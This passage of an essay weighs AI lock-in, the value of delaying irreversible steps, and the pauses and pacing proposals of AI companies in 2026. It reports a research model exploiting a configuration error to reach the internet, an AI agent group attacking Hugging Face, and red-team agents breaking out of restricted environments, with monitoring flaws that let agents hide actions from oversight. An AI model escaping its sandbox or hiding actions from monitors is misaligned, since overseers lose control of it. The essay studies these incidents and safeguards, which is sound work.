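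Jedlička objects that the people in such scenarios hardly resist. English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, as the Luddites had earlier smashed textile machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI, and won rules on its use. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

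Resistance would make the change much harder to miss, but it might still be impossible to stop. The machine-breakers lost, and people whose jobs depended on AI companies would have reasons to defend those companies, as Jedlička acknowledges. He suggests that the greatest disruption might come from the expectation of powerful AI, before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". Everybody would notice a violent conflict over AI, but they might not know whether the fears about the machines would ever come true.

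### Bostrom's tracks

Nobody plans gradual disempowerment, but people might also lose later choices because somebody deliberately uses AI to make one set of values or rulers permanent. Bostrom described an early version of this idea in the 1998 exchange that Hanson organised, while arguing against the claim that nobody could predict anything beyond the singularity.

Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence would have technology advanced enough to shape the world to fit its values. Those would be its makers' values unless they had made a mistake, and it would have no reason to change them. The future might therefore contain a number of "tracks", each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies one set of values. His example of a possible but unlikely value was a wish to turn as much of the universe as possible into park benches. Once events were on a track, they would follow it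 to the end. He called this the track hypothesis.

If Bostrom was right, the decisive moment would come when the makers settled the machine's values, or perhaps when it became clear who the makers would be. The world might look normal that day. But his hypothesis depends on one set of values prevailing. If several superintelligences with different values had to bargain, the result might be a compromise that kept changing with their relative strength. Bostrom suspected, but did not show, that there would be no such rivals.

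### How AI could keep an institution stable

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made a more technical case. They argued that people with AGI could record a set of values exactly and build institutions that would pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They wrote partly to fill a gap in Holden Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century in history, partly because it might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky admitted that his case for such stability was "pretty hand-wavy".

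The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their method in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes every military and police robot obey it. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places. Since the working systems will change as they learn, it regularly reloads an original copy to check that they have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

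The copies are the strongest part of the plan. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, that failures are independent, and that the survivors replace any lost copies at the end of the year:

| Copies | Chance that all fail in one year | Average time until they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 million years |
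| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion years |

Human institutions can't do this, because successors are never exact copies. But the calculation no longer holds if something can destroy or corrupt every copy at once, such as a war or a flaw in the original design. If such an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the institution will last at most about 1,000 years on average, however many copies it keeps.

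The originals may not have the answers either. Madison and Hamilton helped write and defend the Constitution in 1787 and 1788, but by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Copies of a single AGI would be less likely to disagree, but they could all be wrong about a situation their makers had never considered. The plan also requires rulers to make an AGI do exactly what they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

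### MacAskill's case and the reasons for doubt

MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that people can't leave, because rulers who could change a society but never will may fix its future just as firmly. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, under which a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out falls sharply. On this definition, lock-in can happen long before the outcome appears. People at the time would have to recognise it from a change in probabilities, which nobody can observe directly.

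History so far has been full of upheavals, so one might expect the future to be too. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He thinks that advanced AI could remove several causes of upheaval:

- Rulers die and their successors have other ideas. Stalin's successors denounced him within three years of his death, but a Stalin who could copy his mind might have staffed the whole government with himself.
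- Children don't inherit their parents' values exactly. People who could design the minds of the next generation could make sure that it approved of the regime, and people who could edit their own minds might make their own beliefs unshakeable.
- New inventions upset old arrangements. This would stop if society had discovered nearly everything there was to discover.
- Rivals compete and invade. A single dominant power would have no rivals, and if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely.

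Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government able to secure its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone had the means to rule forever.

The method works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough. Suppose the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage. After ten stages it would have ruled for 10,230 years, but the chance of getting that far is 35 per cent, and it approaches zero as more stages are added. If the risk instead halves at every stage, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent. Each stage is also twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk has to fall by three quarters every time, which no government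 has come close to achieving.

Many regimes have expected to last longer than they did. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union, whose anthem called it unbreakable, broke up in 1991 after 69 years. MacAskill cites religious and political purges as evidence that rulers will try to entrench themselves. In one of his examples, a crusade that began in 1209 helped to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, by 1350. In another, Mary I of England burned Protestants in the 1550s to restore Catholicism, but within a few years her half-sister Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Mary failed because she died without a Catholic heir, and MacAskill thinks technology could prevent this kind of accident.

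The historical record is therefore good evidence mainly about rulers who age and depend on other people. But it also shows that confident people often misjudge what could bring them down, and a regime that relied on AI would face dangers no ruler has met before. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good or bad the long-term future could be, leaving most of it unresolved.

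As one example, he thinks the founders of the United States may already have locked in some of their values. This would be true if their country is the first to build superintelligence and then bases lasting institutions on those values. The point of no return might then have been in 1787, but the delegates in Philadelphia could not have known it, and it could be confirmed only much later.

### Whose choices are lost

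An individual can lose a choice that a government could restore. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become hard to avoid once most other people use it, much as people now need lawyers to deal with courts. Someone who refused to use it might be unable to bank, find work or follow her friends' conversations. A government could still require companies to offer a service without AI, much as Norway strengthened customers' right to pay cash in shops in 2024.

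A state can lose a choice that humanity still has. A government that kept AI out of its army while its neighbours did not might soon be unable to defend itself, but it could safely keep AI out if they all agreed to do the same. One state could also use AI to lock in its own constitution without binding anyone else. MacAskill thinks such an arrangement could last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could permanently hold its share of power. Until then, people elsewhere could live differently, and outsiders could end the arrangement.

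Humanity as a whole loses a choice when no group of people could restore it. A world dictatorship would not quite meet this condition, because the dictator could change his mind or give up power. The future would still be open, but only one person could decide it. Fertiliser is the opposite case, because nearly every farmer is free to stop buying it, but humanity as a whole can't do without it.

### When technology adds choices

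New technology can also free people from older constraints. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades, because farmers depended on nitrate from the deserts of Chile and the deposits would run out. Haber's process ended that dependence by letting countries with no deposits make their own fertiliser, but people then came to depend on synthetic fertiliser.

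AI might widen choice in similar ways. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests, which would give a poor tenant some of the expert help that a large company can afford. If AI speeds up medicine and engineering, it could also let people reverse harms they now consider permanent.

People have partly undone one loss that seemed final. The black-footed ferret is a North American species, and by the late 1980s every breeding animal descended from only seven founders. The genetic variety of all the other ferrets seemed lost. In 1988, before anyone had cloned a mammal from an adult, biologists froze cells from Willa, a female who left no living descendants. Scientists produced a clone of her in 2020, and another of her clones had young in 2024.

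## How to decide before the evidence is complete

The biologists who froze Willa's cells in 1988 did not know whether anyone would ever be able to use them, but freezing a few cells cost little and kept a choice open. Keeping choices open about a powerful technology requires more sacrifice, because people may have to do without its benefits while they wait. They may still lack the evidence they need afterwards.

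### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time people see the need, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

One of his examples was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog over Los Angeles partly to car exhaust. By then many people there could not get to work without a car.

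Controlling the car late was expensive but possible. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which remove much of the pollution from exhaust without requiring people to stop driving. Collingridge's dilemma is more serious when nobody can repair the harm without giving up the technology, or when the harm comes too fast for a remedy that takes decades.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why evidence about a technology's effects comes late. An early technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only when people deploy it widely and build it into their economy. People learn about a technology largely by using it, so they may learn very little if they simply wait.

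### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the value of waiting before developing wild land. Suppose a government could flood a valley to make a reservoir. If it waits and learns that the valley has little value, it can still build the dam, but if it builds first and then learns that the valley was precious, it can't get the valley back. Waiting lets the government use what it learns, so waiting has extra value even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

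Economists call this extra value quasi-option value or, loosely, option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible action. It exists only if they can learn something while they wait.

An invented example shows how much depends on the learning. A government is considering a step that it can never undo. The result will be worth +60 with probability 0.6 and −80 with probability 0.4, so going ahead is worth, on average,

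0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 80 = 4

That is slightly better than never taking the step, which is worth 0. The government could also wait a few years, at a cost of 10 in lost benefits. If waiting reveals the truth, it will go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 60 − 10 = 26

If waiting reveals nothing, the government faces the same gamble as before but has paid 10, so waiting is worth −6.

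Real evidence usually falls between these extremes. Suppose that the government gets a signal that is right with probability q, whatever the truth is, and that it does what the signal recommends. In the good case it goes ahead if the signal is right, and in the bad case it goes ahead if the signal is wrong. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 60 × q − 0.4 × 80 × (1 − q) − 10 = 68q − 42

| Accuracy of the signal (q) | Value of waiting and following it |
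|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | −8 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 12.4 |
| 0.9 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 26 |

Waiting is better than going ahead at once only if 68q − 42 is more than 4, which requires q to be above about 0.68. A signal that is right two times out of three is not quite accurate enough. If q is 0.5, the government would do better to ignore the signal and go ahead, which gives −6.

If people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect, the signals they get beforehand will be poor, and just waiting for better ones will waste time. This counts against treating late recognition as a reason for delay. But the government in the example can improve its position in other ways.

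It could invest in better measurement. With a signal of accuracy 0.6, its best choice is to go ahead, which is worth 4, and with a signal of accuracy 0.8, its best choice is to wait, which is worth 12.4. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 8.4 for the improvement.

The government could also look for a version of the step that it can reverse. Suppose that undoing the step in the bad case limits the loss to 30 instead of 80, and that the government notices the failure in time with probability r. Going ahead is then worth 4 + 20r. If the government always notices in time, the value is 24, almost as much as waiting for perfect evidence. It has to recognise a failure before the point of no return, but it doesn't have to predict the outcome beforehand.

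Many choices are also a matter of degree. A government could try a system in one city before using it everywhere. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard results about option value have to be modified when people can choose how much to develop, rather than only all or nothing.

Nobody has reliable figures like these for advanced AI, and small changes to them matter. If the probability of the good result is 0.55 instead of 0.6, going ahead is worth −3 on average, and a government without further evidence should never take the step. A slight disagreement about the odds may therefore lead two people to opposite decisions while the evidence is missing.

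### Whether people would learn anything from a delay

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, changed his mind about slowing AI down because he thought people could now learn more from a delay. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study the risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers current models a "gold mine" of insight. If a slowdown gave researchers "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

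In the example's terms, Amodei claims that q was too low in 2023 and is high enough now. This is plausible because researchers can now examine real misbehaviour, such as the attack on Hugging Face, whereas before they had to imagine it. The claim also fits Collingridge's view that people learn about a technology once it exists.

But the same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei's reason for slowing down now is his worry that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. If he is right, the next generation of models may be too dangerous to learn from in the same way.

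### Thresholds fixed in advance

People who have to judge uncertain evidence under pressure may find reasons to carry on. To prevent this, they can decide beforehand what evidence will count and what they will do when they see it.

Anthropic had such a rule in February 2025, when it was about to release its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), its safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. The company's policy sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If these safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model temporarily or postpone its release. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

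The company lost a few days to this false alarm while competitors were about to release their own models and Amodei was completing a large investment round. He called the decision painful. The policy made it easier because the company had already agreed on what to do.

The right balance between false alarms and delay depends on how much harm each does, as in the statistical tests for a change of trend. If a pause would do 1 unit of harm but prevent 100 units if the alarm is genuine, it is worthwhile when the chance of a genuine alarm is above 1 per cent. If the pause would do 50 units of harm, that chance must be above 50 per cent.

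In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing AI activity before a suspected security violation is confirmed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated monitors watch the company's most capable models while they train or use tools. When the monitors detect a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models. OpenAI can stop a training run whenever there is doubt because a single run is easy to restart, but halting a whole company's research for months would require stronger evidence.

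Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up its own development, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. People can agree on this threshold in advance but may struggle to tell when it has been crossed. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8 times, includes values well below and well above a doubling. Requiring the doubling to be sustained also adds a delay. If it has to last six months before it counts, AI will have made a year's progress at the old pace by then. Another 22 weeks' worth would follow during an eleven-week study like METR's.

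A company can also abandon its own rule. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible because a pause prevents little harm if a rival is about to release a similar model anyway. But companies are most likely to neglect safety when competition is close, and the new policy let Anthropic continue development in that situation. Thresholds that a company sets for itself therefore give outsiders little assurance unless somebody else can enforce them.

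### What people asked for in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development, including technical tools, rules and institutions.

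The signatories want to be able to brake if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but the statement does not call for a pause. The signatories also disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted to slow down, but observed that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Shivam in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

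Building tools to slow or stop technological growth before anybody needs them is a good example of option value, since it keeps a choice open without requiring people to agree on when to use them. The effort lies mainly in inventing the tools and negotiating over them. The main risk is that governments would use them badly or too readily.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked companies to begin slowing down. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed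 a slower pace.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic paused several kinds of work in 2026. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a model and gives it general abilities from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
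| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Security testing |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research projects and most products |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. The company used the two weeks to make its research systems more secure. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

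The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

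The company learned so much in eleven days because it looked for weaknesses. If it had only left its computers idle, the flaws would still have been there on 1 October. The pause also shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced training and restart it, though it gives little evidence of whether all the leading companies could stop together.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the day before, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during an earlier review. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting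 its working safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to an incident, and said the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Amodei acknowledged smaller research projects would make up for part of the lost time.

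The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. The company also decides for itself when it has made enough progress. It had released new models on 9 November and sold shares to the public for the first time ten days later, so it had commercial reasons to look responsible. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

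These pauses were all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Anthropic had earlier held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. But this was a delay in releasing the model, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### The position in December 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced Anthropic's delay, also proposed principles for a federal law. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down enough to build AI safely. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. Regulators could block the training or use of a model if its risks were unacceptable.

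He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advanced the state of the art, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more capable successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety research.

The length of the wait determines how many generations of AI can follow one another in a year:

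| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

A minimum wait would rule out the ever shorter rounds of improvement that hyperbolic growth requires, but each round could still bring a larger improvement than the last. The company would also have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, but the same experiment may serve both.

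A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether companies can reliably monitor what a model does.

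OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that these figures are hard to compare between laboratories. They also don't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published its progress on this measure, but calculated the figures with internal code, so nobody else can check them.

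One difficulty is that models split text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose one model predicts whole words with a perplexity of 100, and another predicts the same text equally well but splits every word in two. The second model's perplexity per piece is only 10, because 10 × 10 is 100. Companies could correct for this, but they would first have to agree on a method and a text.

In early December these were still proposals, and the companies disagreed in practice about how much to slow down. Google had released four advanced models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that rivals will adopt the practices of a leading company with good safety standards, but Mowshowitz points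 out that such a company also draws them into racing towards superintelligence.

### What delay costs

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI led to a treatment that saved a million lives a year, each week of delay would mean about 19,000 more deaths, which speeding up later could not reverse.

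A week's delay in training a model would not necessarily delay the treatment by a week, since doctors would also have to test the treatment on patients and hospitals would have to adopt it. Researchers can also keep using existing models during a pause. But anyone who supports a long delay should count such losses, which the worked example includes in the loss from waiting. If that loss were 35 instead of 10, even perfect evidence would not be worth the wait.

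### Rivals who do not stop

A company or country that waits keeps its choice open only if nobody else makes the choice for it. Suppose that the government in the example is waiting for perfect evidence, and that with probability s a rival takes the irreversible step in the meantime. If everybody then gets the same result, good or bad, waiting is worth

26 − 32s

Waiting is better than going ahead at once only if s is below about 0.69. If the signal's accuracy were 0.8, s would have to be below about 0.46. Rivals therefore weaken the case for waiting more when the evidence is poorer. The calculation doesn't include any advantage of being first, such as military power or the chance to take the step more carefully than the rival would. But every competitor can make that argument, and nobody will wait if they all act on it.

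Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that companies will hold back for long when there is so much money to be made. The article contrasts them with the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules for new DNA experiments. Those biologists were competing for discoveries, but they had no investors expecting hundreds of billions of dollars in return.

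Governments have not agreed to slow down either. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making. Its suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wanted international cooperation but also continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

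American companies also face a legal obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid much of this problem, which is one reason the companies have asked for government help.

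### Restrictions that are hard to lift

A restriction on a new technology can also be hard to reverse, and it can outlast the reasons for it. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it also covered any quieter aircraft that engineers might design. The president did not order the aviation regulator to repeal it until June 2025.

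The biologists' restrictions on DNA experiments were easier to lift. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments voluntarily. After the Asilomar meeting most of the work could resume under safety rules, which governments relaxed over the following years as experience suggested the danger was smaller than feared. Researchers had strong reasons to want the rules lifted, and they could gather evidence about the danger in special laboratories while the rules were in force.

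Rules for AI might create a group that benefits from keeping them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI company, argues in the Freedom Bunker article that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let established companies write them and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for making AI trustworthy but none for the officials who would have the power to stop it. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the leading edge, so they would exempt most small firms but cover any newcomer that came close enough to compete with Anthropic.

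Legislators could reduce this danger by giving restrictions an expiry date, so that supporters would have to argue for renewal. Amodei's waiting period would end after 60 to 90 days, although Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would let the responsible agency extend it. Officials would then need rules for when to stop extending it, agreed as carefully as the thresholds for starting it. But a restriction with a fixed end may lapse before researchers have found the evidence it was meant to give them time to collect.
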